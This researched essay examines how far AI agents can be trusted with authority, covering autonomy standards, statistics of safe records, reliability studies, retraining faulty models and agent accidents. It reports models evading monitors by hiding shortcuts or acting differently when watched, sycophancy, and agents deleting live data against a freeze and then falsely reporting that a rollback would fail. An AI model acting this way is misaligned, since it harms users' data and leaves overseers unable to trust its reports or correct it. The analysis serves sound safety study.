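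The defence department's own engineers have known about the general problem for some time. According to slides from a 2023 conference of the NDIA, an American defence-industry association, 882E contained no guidance on AI or machine learning. *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications* (Mutuel, 2024) presented an Army scheme with levels ranging from AI that assists a person to AI whose decisions nobody can override.

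No published work from 2025 or 2026 appears to apply the standard's control categories and matrix to a general-purpose agent. Boston and colleagues borrow its severity scale but redefine Catastrophic as a failure that compromises the whole business process. Others have created new scales of autonomy. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), by Feng, McDonald and Zhang, defines five levels by the user's role, from an operator who directs every action to an observer who can only watch. It proposes certificates that would cap the level at which an agent may run. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts these levels and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones.

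The closest match to the military approach comes from the oil company ExxonMobil. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) rates what an agent can do separately from what the company allows it to do. The agent's ability sets the highest level of autonomy available, and reviewers choose a lower level if the risk would otherwise be too great. At the third of the five levels, an agent may carry out a series of actions if a person approves them, someone can reverse them, or there is another way to limit the damage. At the fourth, nobody approves individual steps and some actions may be irreversible. The company has used the method to give a data-engineering agent less autonomy than it could technically handle. The paper supports the method with that example rather than with accident rates.

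Zheng and colleagues thus accept the ability to undo an action as an alternative to approving it. In the formula, approval reduces the chance that an error gets through, while the ability to undo it reduces the loss. Undoing works well for a coding agent whose changes go into a version-control system, which keeps the earlier versions, but not for an agent that controls a chemical plant. Zheng and colleagues use the same two examples to show that reversibility depends on the application.

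Rating each of an agent's permissions may be more practical than rating the agent as a whole. The Department of War's *AI & Agentic Workflow Design and Governance*, a playbook for the US military's software teams, sets an agent's autonomy task by task. Suppose a company's agent can propose code for a person to approve, delete files that remain recoverable for a month, and erase the live customer database along with its backups. The first two permissions leave time for someone to prevent or repair the damage, but the third does not. The company could then focus its testing on the third permission or remove it.

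## Does a safe record show that software can be trusted with more authority?

A company that rates each of an agent's permissions separately still has to decide when to grant the dangerous ones. A common approach is to start the agent on minor tasks and give it more authority as it performs well. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to work this way. They argue that a system will have to perform reliably in less critical settings long before anyone lets it make consequential decisions, and that failures along the way will lead to redesign.

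Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate this with a robot sent to fetch paperclips from a store as quickly as possible. If the robot took the order too literally, it might ignore traffic laws or try to steal the paperclips. Its owners would immediately shut it down and redesign it, before it could do anything worse. They call this process "a fundamental feature of how organizations adopt technology". If they are right, most defects would come to light while they could still do little harm, which is the premise missing from the inference from "bug" to "low risk".

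Narayanan and Kapoor rely on several institutions to keep companies from skipping steps. Regulators such as the FDA supervise medical devices, and the European Union's AI Act sets strict requirements for high-risk uses. Liability makes companies pay for the harm they cause, and an unsafe company can lose its reputation or its licence. Their main evidence is the self-driving car industry. Waymo expanded cautiously and now leads the market, whereas Cruise expanded more aggressively, lost its licence and was due to close in 2025. Uber, which had a lax safety culture, had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that safety helped some of these companies succeed where others failed. That seems plausible, though the comparison covers only a few companies, which differed in other ways too.

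They accept that these pressures are weaker when harm is hard to trace. Investigators can usually link a car crash to a particular car, but researchers still disagree about how much harm social media's recommendation algorithms have done, and regulators have been slow to act on them.

### What a clean record can rule out

If a system has the same chance, p, of failing on every trial, and the trials are independent, its chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually reject any failure rate that would have produced such a record less than 5 per cent of the time. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives an upper limit for p of about 3/n.

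The cancer center in Tyler had treated more than 500 patients with its Therac-25 before its first serious accident. By itself, that record ruled out only accident rates above about 0.6 per cent (3/500). The machine could still have been giving a massive overdose to one patient in 170 on average.

The table applies the same rule to longer records:

| Record without a failure | Highest failure rate it leaves open |
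|---|---|
| 500 patients | 1 in 170 patients |
| 3,000 invoices | 1 in 1,000 invoices |
| 275 million miles without a death | 1 death in 92 million miles |
| 3 billion hours | 1 failure in a billion hours |

The mileage comes from a study by Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. Strigini (2021) cites their calculation that 100 cars driving continuously at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover it. The resulting limit on the death rate is close to the rate for ordinary American driving. Waymo's cars had driven almost as far by June 2026, but the calculation requires the whole distance to be driven without any deaths and without changes to the car. Waymo changed its software during that time.

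The last row shows the usual target for catastrophic failures in airliners. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 1,000 years to fly three billion hours.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that "95 per cent confidence" in such a limit means a system with a higher failure rate would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of passing the test. It does not mean the system is 95 per cent likely to be safe, because that probability also depends on what people had reason to believe before the test.

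The rule assumes that the risk stays constant and that somebody notices every failure. Both assumptions were false for the Therac-25. The Tyler operator typed faster as she gained experience, which made the fatal error easier to trigger. Months after the overdoses in Georgia and Ontario, AECL told the Yakima hospital that there had apparently been no similar injuries.

A record can also include every failure but omit what kind each one was. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a self-driving car's safety monitor, which can fail by intervening needlessly or by not intervening when it should. They found that if a log doesn't distinguish the two kinds of failure, an assessor can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when trying to use the data cautiously. A company that counts only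 an agent's "failed tasks" could make a similar mistake, since an unfinished report and a deleted database would each count once.

### Why more testing doesn't reach very high reliability

Bounds like these say little about the question a buyer usually has, which is how long the system will keep working. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, worked this out for a program that has already run for a time t₀ without failing. If observers start with no opinion about its failure rate, the chance that it runs for a further time t without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without a failure, the formula gives:

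| Further hours | Chance of no failure |
|---|---|
| 10 | 99% |
| 100 | 91% |
| 1,000 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 9% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% |

The program has only an even chance of running without failure for as long again. A clean record therefore supports doing the same work for somewhat longer, but it gives very little assurance about a much longer period.

A developer's past successes are also weaker evidence than one might hope. If all we know about a method is that it has produced n successful systems in n attempts, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that the next one will succeed at (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 92 per cent. Those are excellent odds for a photo app, but an 8 per cent chance of missing the safety target would be alarming in a flight-control system. The formula also assumes that the new system resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini know of no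 convincing way to measure how similar two software projects are.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers running a single copy would wait an average of ten billion hours, or more than a million years, to see it fail. With 10,000 copies, they would still wait an average of 114 years.

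Gradual deployment also involves fixing whatever goes wrong, so Butler and Finelli examined whether repairs would shorten the wait. They used data from an earlier experiment in which researchers removed bugs from six programs one at a time. In one program, the chance of failing on a given input fell from 98 per cent after the first repair to 0.08 per cent after the sixth. But if that trend continued, testers would need to remove 23 bugs to reach the flight target, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs, finding the last bug needed to reach the target would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

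Testing improves reliability more and more slowly because the bugs that cause frequent failures tend to appear first. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running. In tests of a command-and-control system, they found that the average time between failures grew less than fourfold while the total testing time grew almost twelvefold.

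A repair can also introduce a new fault, and they think the only way to become confident that it hasn't is to run the repaired program for a long time without trouble. The redesign that Narayanan and Kapoor expect after each failure may well improve a system, but evidence for the new version has to build up from zero.

Engineers have also tried writing several versions of a program and using the majority result, so that an error in one version is overruled. If three versions each fail once in a million runs, and they fail independently, Butler and Finelli calculate that a system running once a second would fail about once in 100 million hours. If the versions tend to fail on the same inputs, the system could fail as often as about once in 100 hours. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of one program failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were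 independent. Proving that versions fail together rarely enough would take as long as testing a single very reliable program.

These results concern extreme targets. They give no reason to doubt that a company can show by testing that an agent gets fewer than one invoice in 1,000 wrong. Butler and Finelli also allow an exception for systems that act rarely and can be tested quickly. If a system handled one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second, testers could reach the flight target in about 16 months. Few AI agents would qualify, because their tasks take longer to run and someone has to judge whether each result is right.

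### Evidence from outside the record

Airliners fly safely with software that nobody tested for three billion hours before it carried passengers. Littlewood and Strigini accept that such reliable systems exist, but argue that nobody can know a particular system is one of them until people have used it for a very long time. American telephone switches reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990.

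Regulators therefore use other evidence. Littlewood and Strigini discuss aviation guidelines that set no numerical failure rate for software and instead prescribe good development practice, which the two consider well short of a proof. Guidelines in Britain's nuclear industry did not allow anyone to assume that safety-critical software failed less than once in every 10,000 times it was needed, so a plant that needed to be safer than that had to rely on separate safety mechanisms.

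Good evidence about a design can greatly reduce the testing required. Zhao and colleagues developed a cautious way to combine such evidence with road testing for self-driving cars. Suppose assessors want 95 per cent confidence that a car causes fewer than one death in 100 million miles. Under their formula, the car must drive nearly 300 million miles without a death if the assessors begin 50 per cent sure that it meets a target 100 times stricter, but only about 75 million if they begin 90 per cent sure. That initial confidence might come from a simple safety subsystem that brings the car to a stop, since engineers can verify it by conventional methods even when they cannot verify the learned software.

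*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) applies similar reasoning to a gradual rollout. The operator starts on a small scale, which keeps the chance of an early accident acceptably low, then uses the record of safe operation to justify expanding. This gives Narayanan and Kapoor's argument firmer mathematical support. But the operator must already have some reason to think the system is safe, and the record supports only more of the same kind of operation.

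### When the setting changes

Littlewood and Strigini stress that a program's reliability is always specific to an environment. The same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another, and they knew of no way to predict its reliability in one environment from tests in another. Zhao and colleagues likewise say that thoroughly retraining a component, or moving to another country, can change a car's accident rate.

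Removing an interlock is a change of this kind. The Therac-20's good record with patients reflected how its software and protective circuits performed together, so when AECL reused the software routines without the circuits, it had almost no record of how they performed alone.

Some evidence from before a change remains useful afterward. Salako and Muhammad cite methods for using a system's earlier record when there is good reason to believe that the change improved it. Removing a safeguard gives no such reason, but the people who ran the safeguard may have useful information about what it stopped. In the earlier invoice example, the company could easily have a perfect payment record while the employee corrected about ten errors a year. A log of those corrections would show roughly how many wrong payments to expect without the check. The blown fuses at the Chicago center were the same kind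 of warning about the Therac-20.

A log of corrections is much less useful when the company grants a new permission. If an agent has never been able to delete files, the fact that it has never deleted the wrong ones is no evidence of how it will use that ability. Its success at related tasks may justify some confidence, but how much is a matter of judgement. Similarly, Boeing's decades of experience with the 737's trim system were a poor guide to how MCAS would behave.

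A deceptively aligned system's early record would be misleading no matter how long it was, so Narayanan and Kapoor also rely on inspection and outside safeguards.

### How reliable are AI agents?

Narayanan and Kapoor also worked on the most detailed attempt to measure whether agents are becoming dependable. Rabanser and colleagues released the first version of their study in February 2026, covering 14 models released over 18 months. The final version covers 15 models released over 24 months by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Instead of measuring only how often an agent succeeds, it uses twelve measures in four groups:

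| Group | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated attempts at a task have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order and cost about the same |
| Robustness | How much accuracy remains when tools fail, when tools or data change format, and when the user rephrases the request |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, whether it is more confident when it is right, and a combined score |
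| Safety | How often the agent keeps to its rules, and how serious its violations are |

The agents worked on two sets of tasks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding information online and handling files. In τ-bench, the agent plays an airline's customer-service representative who can change bookings and issue refunds. The researchers used 26 of τ-bench's 50 tasks because an earlier study had found errors in the other 24.

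Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. The researchers then paraphrased the instructions in five ways, made tools fail 20 per cent of the time, and changed details such as date formats. They asked the agents after each task how confident they were, and used an AI model to judge whether the agents had broken any rules.

The measure of consistent outcomes is (2s − 1)², where s is the share of attempts that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or always fails at a task scores 1, one that succeeds four times out of five scores 0.36, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. The first version of the study used a faulty formula that gave 0 to any task with mixed results. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online companion, explains the correction, which raised the scores but left the main conclusion unchanged.

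The paper concludes that accuracy rose steadily over the two years while overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains in customer service and hardly any on GAIA. The update added GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and two newer Gemini models. All were noticeably more accurate than earlier models, but GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors on GAIA. Most agents handled failing tools well, but many did worse when someone merely reworded the request. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they have more ways of approaching a task.

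The agents' confidence matters especially for oversight, because a company might want people to check only the cases an agent is unsure about. Recent models are better at estimating their overall success rate. But the most accurate agent on the tracker, which succeeded 80 per cent of the time, scored only 0.54 for telling its successes from its failures, where guessing would score 0.5. Someone who reviewed only its least confident answers would miss many of its mistakes.

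The results were better on safety. Newer models broke far fewer rules, and most violations were minor, though wrong charges and refunds were still the most common kind. But 26 customer-service tasks attempted five times each make only 130 trials. An agent that broke no rules in any of them could still break a rule in more than 2 per cent of attempts, and repeated attempts at the same task provide less evidence than independent trials.

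The gap between accuracy and reliability may also be smaller than it appears. The tracker's accuracy scores range from 17 to 80 per cent and its reliability scores from 0.69 to 0.87, but the two scales are not equivalent. An agent that always fails gets the maximum score for consistent outcomes, which helps to explain why even the least accurate agent scores 0.69 for reliability. The six most reliable agents are also the six most accurate, so the two qualities tend to go together.

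In *New Paper*, a blog post about the first version, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan discuss how they might be wrong. They say that their choice of measures is partly subjective, and that agents would be fully reliable within three years if reliability kept improving in a straight line. They doubt it will, because they expect going from 99 to 99.9 per cent to be about as hard as going from 90 to 99. They also consider whether very high accuracy could make reliability unimportant, and think this would take 99.9 to 99.999 per cent accuracy for unsupervised, high-stakes work. Demonstrating such accuracy would take 3,000 to 300,000 consecutive successes by the 3/n rule.

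The study covers only two sets of tasks and uses only one way of connecting the models to their tools for each. It also leaves out Claude Opus 4.8 and the stronger models released since. Its scores are therefore a poor guide to the best current agents, but they show that for two years a rise in accuracy was weak evidence of a similar rise in reliability.

### Where gradual approval works

Much of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument holds despite these objections. Crude defects tend to appear early, and a few thousand supervised tasks can show that an agent's errors are rare enough for work in which each error is easy to correct. Popular agents could also build up much longer records than any aircraft. An agent that did a million similar tasks a day would complete 30 million in a month. If nothing went wrong, that would be enough to rule out failure rates above one in ten million. But someone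 would have to check the results, and at a million tasks a day, even a rate of one disaster in ten million tasks would mean a disaster every ten days.

The argument is most convincing in fields such as aviation and driverless cars, where someone outside the company can withhold or revoke permission. Approval in these fields also draws on evidence about the design, as well as the record. But *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt on Arguments for High Dependability* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) cites the 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as examples of assessments made before operation that failed badly.

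Most AI agents face no comparable approval. In April 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that they had seen no rapid adoption of AI for consequential tasks, even where there was no regulation, but that it would be important to watch the rate of adoption. By 2026, Rabanser and colleagues were describing agents as "rapidly transitioning" from research prototypes to systems that modify code and manage databases on their own. Coding assistants have spread widely, though they are not fully reliable, because a person usually reviews their work. Rabanser and colleagues warn that an agent that succeeds 90 per cent of the time may be useful with such review but unacceptable without it.

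The study recommends that companies set minimum scores for consistency and safety before moving an agent from a trial into real use. This is sensible advice, but the earlier essay treated step-by-step testing as something organisations already do. Companies that follow the advice will also have to repeat the tests often. All three developers in the study released new models within months of the study's first version, and a company that switches to a new model cannot assume that its old agent's record still applies.

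## Can misbehaviour in a trained model be fixed like a bug in code?

The word "bug" is comforting partly because engineers usually fix bugs. Fixing ordinary code takes four steps. Suppose an online shop sometimes charges a customer twice for delivery. First, a programmer reproduces the fault by placing test orders, and finds that it appears whenever someone enters a discount code after choosing an address. Second, she traces one of these orders through the program until she finds the line that adds the fee again. Third, she changes that line. Fourth, she repeats the order to confirm the fix and runs the shop's older tests to check that nothing else broke. Often she also keeps the order as a permanent test, so that the mistake can't come back unnoticed.

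Any of these steps can be hard. AECL's engineers spent a day in Tyler without reproducing the fault, and correcting one error in the Therac-25 left another in place. But each known error was in a particular part of the program that someone could find and rewrite. A trained model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers that training adjusts automatically, and nobody can read those numbers as instructions. Engineers still follow the same four steps with a model, but each is less certain.

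### Tracing a habit to its cause

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless example. Starting with GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the company's models used more and more metaphors about goblins and gremlins.

A language model picks its words partly by chance, so the same question can get a different answer each time, and one answer that mentioned a goblin was not enough to prove a fault. To confirm the fault, staff had to count words across many conversations. They found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent after the launch. Rare faults are harder to catch. An agent that deletes the wrong file in one task out of 1,000 has about a 90 per cent chance of completing 100 test runs without doing it.

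OpenAI's staff looked for the settings in which goblins were most common, because there was no faulty line of code to find. Users could choose a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT, which accounted for 2.5 per cent of its responses but 66.7 per cent of its mentions of goblins. Goblins were therefore nearly 80 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in the rest. In this kind of training, a scoring system rewards some of the model's answers, which makes similar answers more likely. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets OpenAI checked, the score meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to favour answers that mentioned creatures.

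OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026. It also removed the faulty score from training and filtered out training examples that contained creature words. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it had the habit too. For that model, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, against mentioning the creatures. The instruction suppressed the habit without removing it, and OpenAI published a command that lets users delete the instruction and bring the goblin references back.

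The habit had also spread beyond the Nerdy setting, the only one in which training rewarded mentions of goblins. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion when the model had no instructions to be nerdy. OpenAI thinks later training reinforced the habit by reusing answers that its models had written. Retesting only the Nerdy setting would have missed the third of goblin mentions that occurred outside it.

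OpenAI says some model bugs are easier to trace because a test score drops suddenly and the drop can be linked to a specific change. The model's mentions of goblins took about four months to trace, even though they were easy to count. Bad medical advice would be harder to track, since no single word identifies it.

### Side effects of training

Engineers can't rely on a model to explain its own faults. ICLR Blogposts' *Misalignment Patterns and RL Failure Modes in Frontier LLMs*, a review of research on misbehaving models, describes how Lindsey and colleagues traced how Anthropic's model Claude added 36 and 59. Inside the model, one process estimated the answer while another worked out exact digits. When asked how it had reached 95, Claude instead described the carry-the-one method taught in schools.

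Training can also change behaviour unintentionally. In an experiment by Betley and colleagues, which the same review describes, researchers trained a model to write insecure code without telling the user. The model then gave malicious advice in conversations unrelated to code, and said that AI should enslave humans. Because the researchers had trained it on bad behaviour, the result doesn't show that a well-meant fix would spread as far, but it does show why engineers need to test more than the behaviour they set out to change. Training a model for a new application can also weaken something it learned earlier, a milder and probably more common side effect that Hollander mentions in his article for Foretellix.

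More encouragingly, two teams that followed up on the insecure-code experiment found patterns of activity inside the models that accounted for the broad misbehaviour. They showed that adjusting those patterns could cause or suppress it. This is much closer to locating a fault than retraining the model is.

### Is ordinary software any easier to understand?

The LessWrong essay *Why your boss isn't worried about AI* argues that experience with ordinary software misleads people about AI. Boyd Kane, who wrote it, lists several beliefs that he considers sound for ordinary programs:

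- Faults come from mistakes in the code.
- Careful reading can find them.
- A bug stays fixed.
- The same input gives the same result.
- Developers can build software to meet a specification.

He thinks all of these fail for AI. A large program's code might take up 50 megabytes, but a model learns from thousands of gigabytes of data. One popular dataset would take a person more than 85,000 years to read. When a model misbehaves, its developers can usually only guess which data caused it, so they train it further and see whether the behaviour stops. Even if it does, they know only that it has stopped for the prompts they tried, and another prompt may bring it back.

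Programmers on Hacker News objected, in a discussion that the site frontpage reproduces. One replied that fixed bugs come back all the time, which is why companies keep tests for them. Another pointed out that reading the code often doesn't reveal faults in programs that do several things at once. The Therac-25's race condition was such a fault, and Kane had already conceded in a note that his generalisations don't hold for these programs. A third observed that Chromium, Windows and Linux have grown so large that a lifetime might not be enough to understand any of them fully.

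These objections show that Kane makes ordinary software sound tidier than it is. But developers can repair one part of Windows without understanding all of it, because they can isolate that part and read it. The commenter who raised the Windows example also pointed out that engineers design such a program from an overall plan, whereas researchers built language models largely by trial and error and are still trying to work out why they succeed. Kane added that a program has a finite number of lines, so it makes sense to talk about "all the bugs", though in practice nobody can list them for a large program either.

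Kane also overstates how mysterious models are. OpenAI did trace the goblins to a cause, even if its evidence was statistical.

Another commenter argued that Kane's points matter for software that makes critical decisions unsupervised, such as controlling traffic lights, but hardly apply to coding agents, because a person supervises their work or should. This argument concerns how much authority the software has. If a reviewer reliably catches a model's mistakes, the model's owners can tolerate a defect they don't know how to remove.

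### The flattering update

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made the model flatter users. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). ChatGPT had 500 million users a week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

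The update combined several changes that had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately. One rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

The company had tested the update in three main ways, and its account explains why none of them stopped the release:

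- Automated tests generally gave good results, but none of the tests that OpenAI used before a release measured flattery.
- In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new version. Flattery could easily have that effect.
- Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

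OpenAI then began adding tests for flattery to its release process and committed to blocking a release over behaviour problems even when it can't measure them precisely.

Under OpenAI's written guidelines, the model was not supposed to flatter users. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) he was concerned that the company had released a model whose goals differed so clearly from the ones the company wanted. The failure is difficult to classify as a coding error or a requirements error. The model broke its written specification, as a program with a coding error does. But it had been trained to maximise rewards that were badly chosen, which is more like a requirements error. Those rewards acted as a second, hidden specification, which an ordinary program does not have.

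Willison (2025), in a blog post that shares OpenAI's title, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, called the episode "an AI personality bug" and compared OpenAI's account to a good report on a service outage. The comparison is fair, since OpenAI noticed the fault, removed it from use and found a plausible cause. But OpenAI removed the fault by withdrawing the update, which would have worked even if nobody had understood the cause. Withdrawing an update also requires an earlier version without the same fault, and the goblins found in GPT-5.5 had already been in several earlier models.

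### Training that hid the shortcuts

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misbehaviour, such as shortcuts, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task as intended. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes what happens when training puts pressure on the written reasoning itself. Google analysed a small training run that did not contribute to any model it released. During the run, words connected with shortcuts became 61 per cent less common, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

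Meanwhile, signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26 per cent more common. If those signs are an accurate guide to the number of shortcuts, the figures work out as follows for every 100 shortcuts at the start of training:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Shortcuts not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

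On these figures, unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled, while mentioned ones fell by only a tenth. Someone who judged the model by its written reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking when it was getting worse.

This could happen without the model planning to deceive anyone. The pressure on its reasoning made it less likely to write about shortcuts, but shortcuts could still earn a high score. In a comparable run without this pressure, words about shortcuts stayed about as common throughout, which suggests that the pressure caused the drop. This is only one small run, and the result depends on how well Google could detect shortcuts that the model didn't mention. But it agrees with earlier work described in ICLR Blogposts, in which Baker and colleagues found that penalising misbehaviour that a monitor had detected could lead a model to misbehave in ways the monitor missed.

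A programmer can make a similar mistake by deleting an error message without fixing the error, but she can see what she deleted. In Google's run, training removed the warning automatically.

### How far testing can go

Hollander is more optimistic than Kane. He argues that systematic testing can find most of the AI failures people see today, and that engineers can then fix them.

In his example, an imaginary medical AI learned to respond to the doctor's presence instead of the severity of the case. A tester who lists severity and the doctor's presence as separate conditions can see that one combination is missing, a severe case with no doctor. Running that combination exposes the fault. Real systems involve far more conditions, so testers use software to generate the combinations. Testers find faults this way by observing behaviour, so the method can work even though a model has no faulty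 line of code to read.

Hollander bases "most" on his experience with chips and self-driving vehicles and on a tentative reading of Anthropic's system card for Fable 5, not on a count. His claim also covers only observed failures, which are the ones that tests or users can catch. He accepts that nobody can write down every requirement in advance, so testers will keep discovering new ones.

He also says the method stops working when a system adapts to the tests. If a model can tell a test from real use and behaves well only in the test, running more tests will just produce more good results. The cause may be innocent, for example if the model has learned to respond to an unrealistic detail that appears only in simulations. But ICLR Blogposts describe experiments in which Greenblatt and colleagues found that some models changed their behaviour when they inferred that someone was monitoring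 them. They sometimes spelled out this strategy in their private working notes. The system card for Fable 5 reports that the model showed stronger internal signs of recognising an evaluation during coding training than in normal use. Hollander adds that there is no sign yet of the model behaving differently as a result.

### How the older accidents compare

Neither the Therac-25 nor MCAS behaved differently because it was being tested. AECL's engineers missed the Tyler fault because they typed too slowly, and the machine would have responded the same way to anyone who typed fast enough. Boeing never simulated the unwanted 2.5-degree stabiliser movement that the Lion Air crew later faced. In both cases, testing the right conditions would have revealed the danger. Ordinary software can detect a test, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did when they cut their emissions during inspections, but only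 because engineers wrote code to do it. A model might learn to do this without anyone intending it, and then even a test of the right conditions could miss the danger. In this respect, comparing AI misbehaviour to the older software failures may understate the problem.

The comparison may overstate the problem of withdrawing a faulty system. OpenAI could replace GPT-4o for every user in about a day because the model ran on computers that the company controlled. Repairs to the older systems took longer. The Patriot's corrected software took ten days to reach Dhahran and arrived a day too late, and the redesign of MCAS took nearly two years. A fairer comparison is with the orders to stop using the Therac-25 and the 737 MAX, which left hospitals without a treatment machine and airlines without aircraft. ChatGPT's users went back to the previous version. A company has less reason to wait for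 proof that something is wrong when withdrawal causes so little disruption.

A developer can restore an earlier version only for models it hosts itself. If people have downloaded a model to their own computers, nobody can make them all switch back. Restoring an old model also doesn't undo harm the new one has already done. The flattery stopped when OpenAI restored GPT-4o's previous version, but if a faulty agent has deleted a company's records, switching to an older model will not recover them.

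## What happens when AI agents with wide permissions make mistakes?

In the best-documented accidents with AI agents, an agent deleted a company's data or took down a running service. The agent's mistake started each accident, but the size of the loss depended largely on what the agent could access and whether a copy of the data existed elsewhere.

### What agents may do without asking

Until August 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked its user by default to approve each action, such as changing a file or running a command. Many users turned this off. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, and people who had used it for 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared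 with 5 per cent for new users. A turn is the work the agent does before it stops or someone stops it. Anthropic suggests that experienced users have moved from approving every step to watching the agent and stepping in.

The median turn lasts about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns lasted at least about 25 minutes in autumn 2025 and more than 45 minutes by early January 2026, after which that threshold fell slightly.

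Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks switched off. In August the company replaced the permission prompts on most individual and team plans with "auto mode", in which an automated check reviews each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems.

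Outside Claude Code, Anthropic examined nearly a million actions that its customers' agents took through its programming interface. About 80 per cent came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, and 73 per cent appeared to have a person involved in some way. Only 0.8 per cent looked irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 actions. Anthropic's example is sending an email to a customer. The percentages are rough because Claude classified the actions and Anthropic could not see what its customers' systems did with the agents' output.

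Personal agents, such as OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse, act through their users' own accounts. In November 2026 OpenAI gave Dots a way to pay for things. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) explains that the agent never gets the card details and that every purchase requires a security check. According to Steele's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (2026), the user reviews the items and total, chooses a card and confirms with something like a fingerprint. A fingerprint is a good interlock because the agent can't supply one, but OpenAI expects users to delegate more over time.

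### Replit's code freeze

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an application with an AI agent from Replit, a company that sells coding tools. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted his live database during a "code and action freeze", when nobody was supposed to change anything. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a database to an earlier state, would not work. He tried it anyway and got the data back. If he had believed the false report and given up, it could have done more harm than the deletion. The agent also wrote that it had panicked, but this is weak evidence of why it deleted the data, just as Claude's account of its arithmetic is weak evidence of how it calculates.

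The freeze was only an instruction, and the agent still had the permissions to violate it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion should never have been possible. The company began separating development databases from live ones automatically, improved its rollback system and started work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. With the databases separated, an agent that ignores a freeze can damage only the development copy, unless it finds another way to reach the live database.

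### Amazon's Kiro

In December 2025 Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had a 13-hour interruption to Cost Explorer, which customers use to examine their spending. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes, and that it had decided to "delete and recreate the environment" (*Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*).

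Amazon attributes the interruption to user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and says the Financial Times was wrong to blame AI. It says the interruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions and that no customers contacted it about the problem. Amazon told the newspaper that Kiro asks for authorisation by default but that the engineer had broader permissions than expected, which it called "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue".

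These two accounts are mostly compatible, since the newspaper's sources describe what the agent chose to do and Amazon explains why nothing prevented it. Amazon is right that the same permissions would have let a person or any other tool delete the environment, but that doesn't explain why Kiro chose such a drastic repair. Amazon's employees said that the company gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers who ran them, and that nobody had required the usual approval from a second person. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

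The Financial Times also reported an earlier disruption involving another of Amazon's AI tools. Amazon told the newspaper that this incident did not affect any customer-facing AWS service, and later called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false".

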